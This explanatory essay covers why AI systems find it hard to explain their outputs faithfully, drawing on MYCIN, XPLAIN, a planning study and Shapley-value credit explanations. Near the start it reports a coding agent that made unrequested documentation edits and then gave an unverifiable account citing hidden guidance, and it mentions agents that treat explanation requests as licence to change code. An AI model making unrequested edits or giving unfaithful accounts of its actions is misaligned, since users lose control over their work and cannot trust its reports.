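# Why It Is Hard for AI Systems to Explain Themselves on Request During Use

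## What it means to ask an AI system for an explanation during a task

An explanation on demand is an account of an AI system's output or action that a user asks for while using the system. The request can be as short as "why did you do that?", and the user usually has a decision to make, such as whether to keep a change to a program or follow a treatment recommendation. Programs have answered such questions since the 1970s, and the research field that studies them is now called explainable AI. The early programs followed rules that people had written. Many of today's systems learn their own ways of solving problems from large amounts of data, so there is no written rule that explains what they did.

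The bug report *Agent can mutate repository content for reasons outside user intent*, posted on the user forum of the AI coding tool Cursor, concerns a coding agent, a language model that does programming work in many steps using tools such as a file editor. The user had asked for changes to a project's setup for Ansible, a program that configures servers. Without being asked, the agent also changed mentions of "grep", a standard command for searching text, to "ripgrep", a newer alternative, in the project's documentation. When questioned about the edit, the agent attributed it to internal guidance about its tools, not to anything in the user's project. The user asked for the exact wording of that guidance, and the agent refused to provide it.

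Unrequested edits are common enough that *Wink* (2026), a paper on misbehaving coding agents, lists them as a separate category. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes agents that treat even a request for an explanation as permission to change code.

A good answer to the Cursor user had to be timely, sufficiently detailed, and accurate about the computation that produced the edit. An answer is most useful before the user accepts the edit or the agent builds on it. "Internal guidance" is enough detail for someone who only wants to undo the change, but this user wanted to know whether it was safe to leave the agent alone with the project again, so the wording of that guidance mattered. As for accuracy, the user complained, "I cannot reliably tell whether an edit came from my request" or from the project's own rules or Cursor's hidden instructions.

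Seeing the hidden text would have helped less than the user seems to have hoped. It would have shown that an instruction about ripgrep existed, which is some evidence that the instruction caused the edit, but not proof. To find out, somebody would have to remove the instruction and run the task again, probably several times. The reply on the forum instead suggested a rule telling the agent to leave documentation alone unless asked. That might prevent similar edits, but, as the user pointed out, it doesn't explain why the agent made this one.

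### How a language model and an agent produce their output

A language model takes in text, called its context, and computes what text is likely to come next. The software first splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. The model turns these numbers into long lists of numbers and transforms the lists through many layers of arithmetic, until the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the procedure for the next one, with no step that records a reason. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at billions of computations for every word.

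Many models write out reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this text token by token, like the rest of their output, and it joins the context, so it can influence the answer. It does not necessarily describe how the model arrived at the answer, and users may not be able to read all of it. Bolin (2026) reports in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the reasoning arrives as a readable summary plus an encrypted portion that OpenAI's servers can decode.

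Bolin's account also shows that an agent is little more than a language model and a program that calls it repeatedly. The program sends the model its context, and the model produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a closing message and control returns to the user. Before the user types a first request, the context already holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and rules about permissions. The guidance that the Cursor user wanted to read was presumably in this initial material.

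Suppose the user asks why the agent edited a file. The program appends the question to the conversation, and the model produces an answer one token at a time, just as it produced the edit. The model has the earlier messages and tool calls in its context, and the servers may reuse stored computation for text that has not changed. But no step compares the finished answer with the computation that led to the edit. Long tasks also lose some of the earlier material. Bolin explains that once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a smaller set of items meant to represent it, so the model then answers questions about early steps from a condensed history.

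### Why the three demands conflict

One complete and exact answer to "why did you do that?" would be a printout of all of a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) describes this option and counts it as a true account of the decision, but adds that for all but trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. A person reading one arithmetic operation per second would need almost 32 years to read a billion of them, and a language model performs billions for each word.

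Someone or something has to condense the account of a model's computation, and that takes time. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the pathways their tools exposed inside a model, even for inputs of only tens of words, and that the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. A programmer deciding whether to accept an edit will not wait that long. Faster methods exist, but they either cover less of the computation or let a model write the account without anyone checking it.

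A short answer must also leave causes out, but that alone does not make it false. "I changed the documentation because my instructions prefer ripgrep" omits nearly everything that happened inside the model, yet it could still name the cause that made the difference. If the system instead answers "I changed the documentation for consistency", it could be giving a reason that played no part in the change, and the user can't tell that from the wording.

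### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual terms for this problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. The generator's training favors sentences that sound like good reasons, but nothing ties those sentences to how the other model made its decision.

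An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the program's real reasoning. An obviously useless explanation would have made the judge more cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and would make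 better decisions with the explanations than without them, even though every highlight is random.

Testing for faithfulness therefore means comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour, and every such comparison leans on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently then fails the test.
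- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if its explanations change a lot when the input and output barely change.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A tester can then delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes.

None of these assumptions is reliable. Two students can get the same sum right by different methods, and the words in a sentence do not contribute independently of each other. In practice, researchers have mostly used such tests to identify unfaithful explanation methods. Jacovi and Goldberg expect the tests to keep finding them, because any explanation is an approximation and so loses some information. They conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, and that researchers should ask whether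 an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

How much is enough depends on what the user wants the explanation for, and there is disagreement about this. Sheh and Monteath say that someone who is merely surprised by a service robot may be better off with an account that is easy to accept than with the true one, provided it fits what the robot does. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they require the true reason. This distinction is sensible in principle but hard to apply, as the Cursor user's exchange shows. It began as mild surprise about a word in a document and became an audit within a couple of questions. Sheh and Monteath also note that users may be unable to tell an account drawn from the decision process from one put together afterwards. A system that gives easily accepted accounts by default will therefore sometimes give one to a person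 who is about to rely on it.

### What a "why" question leaves unsaid

It is easier to keep an explanation short once it is clear what the user is asking. Miller (2017) surveyed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, and found that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, and their choice depends on a comparison. A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what the person expected or had in mind instead (the foil).

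Speakers often leave out the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", which could mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, rather than opening the window, or rather than letting Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if it was switching on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. The question to the coding agent is ambiguous in the same way. "Why did you change this file?" might mean why the agent changed it rather than leaving it alone, rather than asking first, or rather than finishing the Ansible work. A remark about a preferred search tool partly answers the first question but doesn't answer the second at all.

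Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, argues that an explanation is easier to give when the foil is known, because it needs to cover only the differences between the actual case and the foil. For example, a program that sorts pictures of small creatures can explain why it labelled one a spider rather than a beetle by saying that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. It doesn't need to mention wings, eyes or stingers. Lipton showed that answering "why P rather than not P?", the obvious default reading of "why P?", amounts to listing all the causes of P. When the user gives no foil, an AI system therefore has to ask for one, which takes time, or guess it.

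Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the view that every "why" question is contrastive, meaning that it asks why one thing happened rather than another. They hold that some questions just ask about a fact, typically out of curiosity, and that a proper answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. During a task, the contrastive reading seems more likely to be right, since people tend to interrupt when something has gone differently from what they expected.

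### Where an answer can come from

A system can answer from a record of the steps it took. For an agent, this is the list of tool calls and results, which the surrounding program has to handle anyway, so producing it takes almost no extra work. The record reliably shows what happened, such as which file the agent opened and which lines it changed. It contains the reason only if the steps are themselves the reasoning, as in a program that works through written rules. Even then, the record may not help a person understand the decision. Sheh and Monteath describe a decision tree, a model made of nested if-then questions, that has to learn the simple boundary where x equals y. It can do this only by splitting the boundary into many small rules, and a person learns as little from reading them as from reading a neural network's weights.

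Explanations can also come from probing, in which a second program varies the input, observes how the output changes, and computes an attribution score for each factor, a measure of how much it contributed to the output. Probing doesn't require access to the system's internals, but it usually requires running the system many times. These scores show which factors mattered, but generally not how the system used them.

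The model's own words are the quickest source of an explanation, and the one most users of a chatbot or coding agent will turn to. A self-explanation is an account that a language model writes about its own output when asked. It can address the user's exact question at whatever length the user likes, and the user can easily ask follow-up questions. The model's own words also include its reasoning text, which it writes before the answer. Because the model learned from a great deal of human writing, including explanations, it can easily make either kind of text plausible, but showing that the text is faithful requires separate evidence.

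Lastly, a tool can read the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that these carry rich information about the model's computations but are opaque to people as raw numbers, so something has to translate them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates them into ordinary sentences, and warns that the sentences can be wrong and take a lot of compute to produce. Interest in such tools has still grown. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can work out more of a problem without writing any of it down, which leaves less to find in their outputs and reasoning text.

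## MYCIN, a medical program that could answer "why" during a consultation

A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. The doctor answered the program's questions about a patient at a terminal, and it then recommended drugs. If a question seemed odd, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN would display the rule that had prompted the question. To answer WHY, MYCIN used a record of its own steps, which is one of the four possible sources of an answer.

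The WHY command grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that displayed the rule MYCIN was trying, written in the programming language LISP. The group realized that an English version would partly justify MYCIN's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a companion command, HOW. The group also surveyed 200 physicians and found that the physicians' most important requirement for a consultation program was good explanations.

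### Working backwards through rules

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its developers had obtained from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes Rule 009 as an example: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is Neisseria. Each conclusion has a certainty factor, which is not a probability but a number between -1 and 1 for how strongly the rule supports the conclusion. The certainty factor in Rule 009 is 0.8.

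The program started from what it wanted to know and worked backwards:

1. It took a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and looked up the rules that reach conclusions about it.
2. It tried these rules in numerical order. If it did not yet know whether a rule's condition held, finding out became a new goal.
3. It pursued the new goal in the same way, and put a question to the doctor when it needed a fact that no rule could supply.

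During a consultation, MYCIN built what its developers called a history tree. For every goal, the tree recorded which questions the program had asked, which rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed.

### What happened when a doctor typed WHY or HOW

Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program needs this fact for Rule 037, which in plain words runs as follows:

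- If the organism is gram-negative,
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it is facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen,
- and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli.

When the user types WHY, the program first restates the question as why it is important to know where the patient caught the infection, since a bare "why" could mean several things. It then states its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and displays Rule 037 in English. The three conditions it has already established come first, each with a number, followed by the unresolved one about the hospital. The display also includes the rule's second conclusion, weak evidence (0.1) for another bacterium, Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

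If the user types WHY again, MYCIN moves one goal up the tree and explains that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to determine the organism's identity. HOW moves down the tree. When the user types HOW 1.3 to find out how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the program cites Rule 027, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the user types HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user had answered.

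This took the program very little work. To answer WHY, it had to find the rule that uses the current goal as a condition and the goal that the rule's conclusion serves, and both were already in the tree. The doctor also got the answer when it was most useful, before replying to the program's question.

MYCIN generated the English wording of its explanations from its rules. The developers had built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template whose blanks the program could fill in. Changing a rule therefore changed both the program's behaviour and its explanation. William Swartout, who worked on a different medical program at MIT, compared this approach with "canned" text that a programmer writes in advance. Swartout (1981) points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a programmer can change the code and forget to update the text,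 so canned explanations can stop being true without anyone noticing.

MYCIN's design made its explanations faithful, but only for what the rules did. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program in which Davis developed the WHY and HOW commands, describes the exceptions. Much of the final drug selection, which aimed to cover the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects, was done in complicated LISP code that the commands could not explain. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up procedure, and explaining them properly to a non-programmer would have taken a long discussion. The chapter ranks accuracy above comprehensibility and ease of use. The designers were tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where the program's behaviour was unimpressive, but decided against it, partly because they also needed the explanations for finding bugs.

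MYCIN could also answer some contrastive questions. A user could ask in ordinary English why the program had ruled out streptococcus. It would look up the rules that could have concluded streptococcus, find Rule 033, and report that it had never tried the rule because the rule required a round organism and this one was already known to be a rod. MYCIN could not answer "why did you ask about that instead of something else?", which a user might naturally wonder when a question seemed odd.

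### Choosing the level of detail

A doctor who wanted more context could keep typing WHY until the program reached its top goal. This was slow when the intermediate steps were obvious, so Davis let the user add a number. The distance from the current question to the top goal counted as 10, so WHY 4 compressed the first four-tenths into a single answer.

That required a measure of the distance between two steps, and TEIRESIAS used the negative logarithm of a rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a factor of 1, so its distance is zero. With natural logarithms, a factor of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.11 and a factor of 0.2 gives about 1.6, so a weak inference counts as a much larger step than a near-certain one. In the chapter's example, MYCIN asks whether a significant number of organisms grew in a culture. Typing WHY three times leads the user through three rules,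 with factors of 0.9, 1 and 0.9. Typing WHY 4 skips the middle of the chain and gives one reason, that the program is working out which organisms the treatment should cover. If that was too brief, the user could type EXPLAIN to expand it.

The measure ignores what the user knows, so a definition counts as no information even for a student who has never heard it. This may not have mattered much in practice, because few people used the feature. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, attribute the low use to the need to add a number, and say it would be better if the system could tell when a summary was appropriate.

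Their own prototype was a partial solution. It asked users to rate their expertise from 1 to 10, and each concept had one score for complexity and another for importance. The program left out concepts that were too simple or too complex for the user, unless they were important enough to include. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told that it raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A person still had to assign all the concept scores by hand.

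### Clancey's criticism: the missing medical reason

William Clancey helped write MYCIN's explanation program, then tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, which went less well than expected. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of his 1983 article, uses a rule about an antibiotic to show what was missing: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

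Doctors follow this rule because tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation, and permanently discolours the teeth. People consider that undesirable, so doctors avoid giving the drug to young children. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. It could cite the rule and show how the rule had affected its advice, but it could not show a student why the rule was true.

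MYCIN's tetracycline rule had never included the reason behind it. The steps from tetracycline to stained teeth are the same for every child, so the program could give correct advice without going through them. Clancey found that doctors often did not go through such steps either. When he asked physicians to justify rules they followed, many could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not reporting steps they consciously used.

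The exchange about the hospital has the same gap. *Explanation* gives the example of a hypothetical user who asks why a gram-negative, facultative rod is likely to be Pseudomonas if the patient caught it in hospital. Some bacteria are especially common in hospitals, but MYCIN had no representation of that fact.

Clancey calls this missing material support knowledge. Some rules need little of it. A rule that identifies an organism by its properties, or that infers from a patient being male that he is not pregnant, makes sense once someone points out what kind of rule it is. Causal rules are harder because their explanations have no natural stopping point. The account of tetracycline could go on to how chelation occurs, which molecules take part, and eventually the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests stopping when the explanation reaches something the listener already understands. Most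 people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, and don't ask why that is undesirable.

He wrote a program that worked this way for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, it explained that alcoholics have low resistance to infection and can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry organisms into the lungs.

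The criticism also covers strategy, meaning the order in which MYCIN pursued its goals. The experts who wrote the meningitis rules had deliberately put the condition "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", but had not recorded why. The order of the rules themselves was usually arbitrary, because MYCIN tried them by number and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. MYCIN could therefore ask about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) for no medical reason. A student could not tell from the display which orderings were deliberate.

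Clancey mostly rejects adding the missing steps to the rules. Many of the causal steps cannot be confirmed in a patient, and experts diagnosing meningitis tend to go straight from weak evidence to likely causes. A program that had to establish how the bacteria reached the brain before it could name them would be worse at diagnosis.

A doctor who asks "why" might want a faithful account of the program's reasoning, and MYCIN already gave one. Adding the story about teeth would not have made it more faithful, since the story played no part in the computation. But the doctor also needs grounds for trusting the rule and for deciding when to break it. A doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth can weigh it against a dangerous infection in a particular child, which is much harder to do knowing only the age limit.

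### XPLAIN: keeping the programmer's reasons

Swartout ran into the same problem with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. When the program requested a patient's blood calcium level and the user typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but told a doctor almost nothing. The program lowers the dose when calcium is high because high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. The programmers knew this when they wrote the code, but the code worked without including the reason. Swartout compares it to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

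The solution in *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) was to have a program write the advisor and record how it did so. Human developers supply two bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds facts, such as what causes what, and the domain principles hold methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug. An automatic programmer uses both to break an abstract goal into smaller steps until it has working code. When a doctor asks for a justification, another component finds the step the advisor is currently carrying out, looks up in the record how that step came to be in the program, and gives the reason in English.

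Swartout rebuilt major portions of the advisor in this way and judged the new explanations superior. They still came from a record, which now covered how the program had been designed as well as what it did for one patient. Developers had to write down the medical facts and methods in a form that an automatic programmer could use, and the justifications could draw only on the facts they supplied.

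### Letting a language model word the explanation

MYCIN's users had to learn its commands, and its English was stiff. A language model can now take free-form questions and phrase the answers in natural prose, while a conventional program still computes the answers. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (March 2026).

Their system helps people plan when they can't achieve all their goals. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both fall in the evening. The system computes conflicts, sets of goals that can't all be met unless at least one is dropped, where dropping any one is enough. It also computes corrections, minimal sets of goals to give up so that the rest become possible. Here dinner and the match form the only conflict, and giving up either one is a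 correction. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, a language model translates the question into a formal query. The explanation program returns the match as the goal to drop, and the language model words this as advice to cancel it.

The study had 131 participants without special expertise. Of these, 66 could type questions or pick from suggestions, with GPT-4.1-mini translating in both directions. The other 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates. Everyone had 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 possible goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for getting close to the maximum of 27.

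The language model made little measurable difference to the plans. Its users averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5, which is not a statistically significant difference, and both groups took about 14 minutes. The language-model group rated the explanations significantly higher on the two questions about helpfulness. They also asked half as many questions, 11.4 on average against 22.8, partly because one question such as "can I add any other goals?" could trigger many formal queries. Within this group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of about 0.33), but this may be because more motivated participants both asked more questions and made better plans.

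Translation did solve a practical problem. People in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, and participants in the main study took 62 percent of theirs from the model's suggestions. The model could also handle follow-up questions and pick a few relevant conflicts out of hundreds. Before answering from a computed explanation, the interface displayed its interpretation of the question, much as MYCIN did when a user typed only WHY.

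But each translation can also introduce an error. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the others it asked for clarification unnecessarily, and in some it treated a new question as a follow-up, so the explanation program never ran. They did not measure whether the worded explanations matched the computed ones. For example, dinner might conflict separately with the match and with a piano lesson, and the model might mention only the match to keep the answer short. The parent would then cancel the match and still be unable to cook. The higher helpfulness ratings don't rule out such omissions, because participants saw only the wording.

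The computed explanations also leave out how the planner searched for a plan, covering only which goals are compatible. If a plan omits a goal that would have fitted, the answer to "why not?" is that the goal can be added, which is useful but does not explain why the planner omitted it. The answers also took considerable computation, so the researchers calculated all the conflicts and corrections beforehand to keep the interface responsive. This meant fixing the list of goals before anyone began.

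### When there are no rules to display

*Explanation* anticipated the difficulty with neural networks, although it does not discuss them. Replaying a program's steps explains its behavior only if the steps are at the right level of detail. A chess program's report that it "picked the best choice" reveals too little, while a list of processor operations would be too detailed to follow. MYCIN avoided both problems because experts had already divided their knowledge into rules that other doctors could read. The chapter warns that the method would not carry over to programs that mainly do arithmetic, such as one that calculates the properties of an electrical network, where a record of every calculation would teach very little physics.

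A neural network is a program of this kind. Software can record its activations, but training does not divide the computation into steps that correspond to medical ideas, so there is no equivalent of Rule 037 to translate into English. There is also no author to consult, because nobody chose the network's individual weights for a medical reason. By contrast, Clancey could go back to the physicians and work out why they avoided tetracycline, and Swartout could capture a designer's reasons while the program was being built.

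MYCIN could show which rule had produced its advice not to give a seven-year-old tetracycline, but it could not explain that the drug can stain a child's teeth. A language model can readily give that reason because medical texts do. Its explanation may be medically sound and still leave open whether the child's age affected the recommendation.

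## A credit decision explained by scoring each factor

Many lenders assess applicants with a model trained on past loans. When the model turns someone down, the loan officer often has no rule to display like MYCIN's Rule 037. The officer or the applicant can still ask which factors drove the decision, and a program can probe the model to give each factor an attribution score.

### The Shapley value

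The best-known way to calculate these scores comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. In a credit decision, the program divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score among the factors in the same way. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP.

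Suppose a bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank approves anyone with 50 or more. The average score is 60. One applicant has missed payments, a debt in collection and a high card balance, and scores 33. The program needs to know what the model would have scored this person if it had known only some of these facts. Since the model cannot run with blanks, the program fills each gap with values from other applicants and averages the results. Three factors make eight combinations:

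| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Missed payments | 42 |
| Debt in collection | 48 |
| High card balance | 51 |
| Missed payments, debt in collection | 42 |
| Missed payments, high card balance | 33 |
| Debt in collection, high card balance | 39 |
| All three | 33 |

Missed payments take 18 points off if the model knows nothing else, but only 6 if it already knows about the debt in collection, because the two facts overlap. The Shapley value is the average contribution over every order in which the model could learn the factors:

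φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of factor i, n is the number of factors, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the factors in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For missed payments, the calculation is:

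| Already known | Change in score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 − 60 = −18 | 1/3 | −6 |
| Debt in collection | 42 − 48 = −6 | 1/6 | −1 |
| High card balance | 33 − 51 = −18 | 1/6 | −3 |
| Both | 33 − 39 = −6 | 1/3 | −2 |

The products add up to −12. The same steps give −6 for the debt in collection and −9 for the card balance. The three values add up to −27, the gap between 60 and 33. Shapley proved that only this formula always divides the whole gap while meeting three other conditions: a factor that never changes the output gets zero, two factors with identical effects get equal values, and when two games are added together, each factor's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

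In Miller's terms, these numbers address the contrastive question "why 33 rather than 60?" The applicant more likely wants to know "why 33 rather than 50?", since 50 would have meant approval. A bank can come closer to answering that question by filling the gaps with data from approved applicants only, but this changes the scores.

### The cost of an exact answer

Every additional factor doubles the number of combinations, and twenty factors have 1,048,576. If the program runs the model once per combination and each run takes one millisecond, twenty factors take about 17 minutes and thirty take more than 12 days. If it averages over 100 other applicants for each combination, twenty factors take about 29 hours. TreeSHAP is a much faster exact method for models built from decision trees, but for most other models the program has to approximate.

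One option is to draw some orders at random and average the contributions. In the example, missed payments come before the debt in collection in half of all orders and contribute −18 points. In the other half, they come after it and contribute −6. An average over 100 random orders will usually be within about 1.2 points of the true −12, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. For twenty factors, 100 orders involve about 2,000 combinations, which take two seconds to run if each needs one run, as before.

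Sampling too few orders can change which factor looks like the main reason for the refusal. With only four random orders, there is a one in sixteen chance that the debt in collection comes before the missed payments in all of them. The program would then report −12 for the debt and −6 for the missed payments, the reverse of the true values.

FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, does most of the computation before anyone asks for an explanation, by training a second neural network to produce the scores. During training, the program picks an applicant and a random combination of factors, and adds up the network's scores for those factors. It compares the total with how far that combination moves the credit model's output from its starting point, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A perfectly trained network would output the exact Shapley values. Once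 trained, the network needs a single pass to produce the scores, so the loan officer gets an answer at once.

The lender has to retrain FastSHAP's network whenever it changes the credit model. Errors are also harder to notice than with sampling, where the spread of the sampled contributions shows roughly how far off the average may be. The network outputs one set of scores without an error estimate, and it may do worse on applicants unlike those in its training data. FastSHAP can make the scores add up to the right total by spreading any shortfall evenly over the factors, so a correct total does not show that the individual scores are right.

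### Why scoring methods disagree

Two simpler methods could use the same eight numbers. One adds each factor on its own to the average applicant, and the other removes each factor from the complete application:

| Factor | Added alone | Removed from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −18 | −6 | −12 |
| Debt in collection | −12 | 0 | −6 |
| High card balance | −9 | −9 | −9 |

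Each method ranks the factors differently, though the arithmetic is correct in all of them. Removing the debt in collection doesn't change the score because the missed payments still keep it low. Adding the debt on its own lowers the score by 12 points. Both results are true of the model, and an applicant who asks "how much did this factor matter?" could mean either one.

Methods also differ in how they fill the gaps. Using random values from other applicants can create unlikely applicants, such as someone with a debt in collection and a spotless payment record, and the model's output for them may mean little. A program can avoid this by taking values only from similar applicants. But then a factor the model doesn't use can receive a score because it tends to occur with one the model does use.

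*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a December 2025 paper on the statistics of explanation methods, argues that much of this disagreement arises because several incompatible explanations can fit the same behavior equally well. In its example, a small system has two internal parts, A and B, that each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The system outputs 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Observing more inputs and outputs can't distinguish between them, so someone has to intervene in the system. For instance, forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the system output 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0.

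The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for those that would come out positive by chance. The equivalent in AI is to run an explanation method on a neural network that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The paper cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues, in which heat maps of the important parts of an image could still look plausible after the researchers had randomized the network's weights.

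The paper's own experiments use language models. In one, a simple classifier had to tell positive from negative film reviews using only the activations of BERT, an older language model. It beat guessing at every layer, but classifiers trained on 100 randomized copies of BERT also did well, and the real model's advantage over them was not statistically significant at any layer. The classifier's success therefore does not show that BERT had computed the sentiment.

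None of these experiments tested Shapley values on credit data. A random credit model still computes something from its inputs, and a chart of its Shapley values could describe that computation correctly. Even so, a chart with sensible-looking factors at the top is poor evidence that the model has learned anything sensible about credit.

The paper proposes comparing the real model with randomized copies. For attribution scores, a tester could measure how well the scores predict the effect of changing the inputs. If the real model does better than all 20 randomized copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. A lender could run this test before anyone asks for an explanation, so it wouldn't have to delay the answer.

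### Whether factor scores improve loan decisions

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan applications, after eight practice ones with feedback. Most had little experience with loan approval. The AI was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It was right on about 83 percent of test cases, but the researchers chose the eight applications so that it was wrong on three.

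One group had no AI help. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four saw all this plus an explanation:

- **Similar cases:** the three most similar earlier applications, with the AI's prediction for each. These had no measurable effect on accuracy.
- **Factor scores:** a bar chart of SHAP values for the eleven facts in the application. The researchers had expected these to work best, but the improvement was not significant (p = 0.035, against a threshold of 0.01 that they had set because they were testing several hypotheses).
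- **Rules:** an if-then rule that matched the AI's predictions at least 95 percent of the time. These showed no significant benefit.
- **Counterfactuals:** three altered versions of the application that would have led to a different outcome. They came closest to the threshold but also missed it (p = 0.015).

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that counterfactuals improved accuracy. That claim rests on a follow-up analysis that also considered whether the AI was right (p = 0.0015). On the usual reading of its figures, counterfactuals had almost no benefit for applications where the AI was right, so they may mainly have helped people reject bad advice. That would be valuable if confirmed, but the researchers had not set out to test it. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than factor scores.

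The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. People agreed with confident predictions significantly more often, and they followed one confident but wrong prediction 85 percent of the time. This is overreliance, accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and researchers have also found it with other decision aids. Ten participants said they needed to know more about where the weights behind the factor scores came from.

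### Questions that the scores cannot answer

People also draw conclusions that factor scores do not support. In the example, the card balance's score of −9 only compares this balance with those of other applicants, so it does not follow that a lower balance would raise the applicant's score by up to 9 points. The model might treat a balance of zero as a bad sign too, or respond only once the balance falls below some level.

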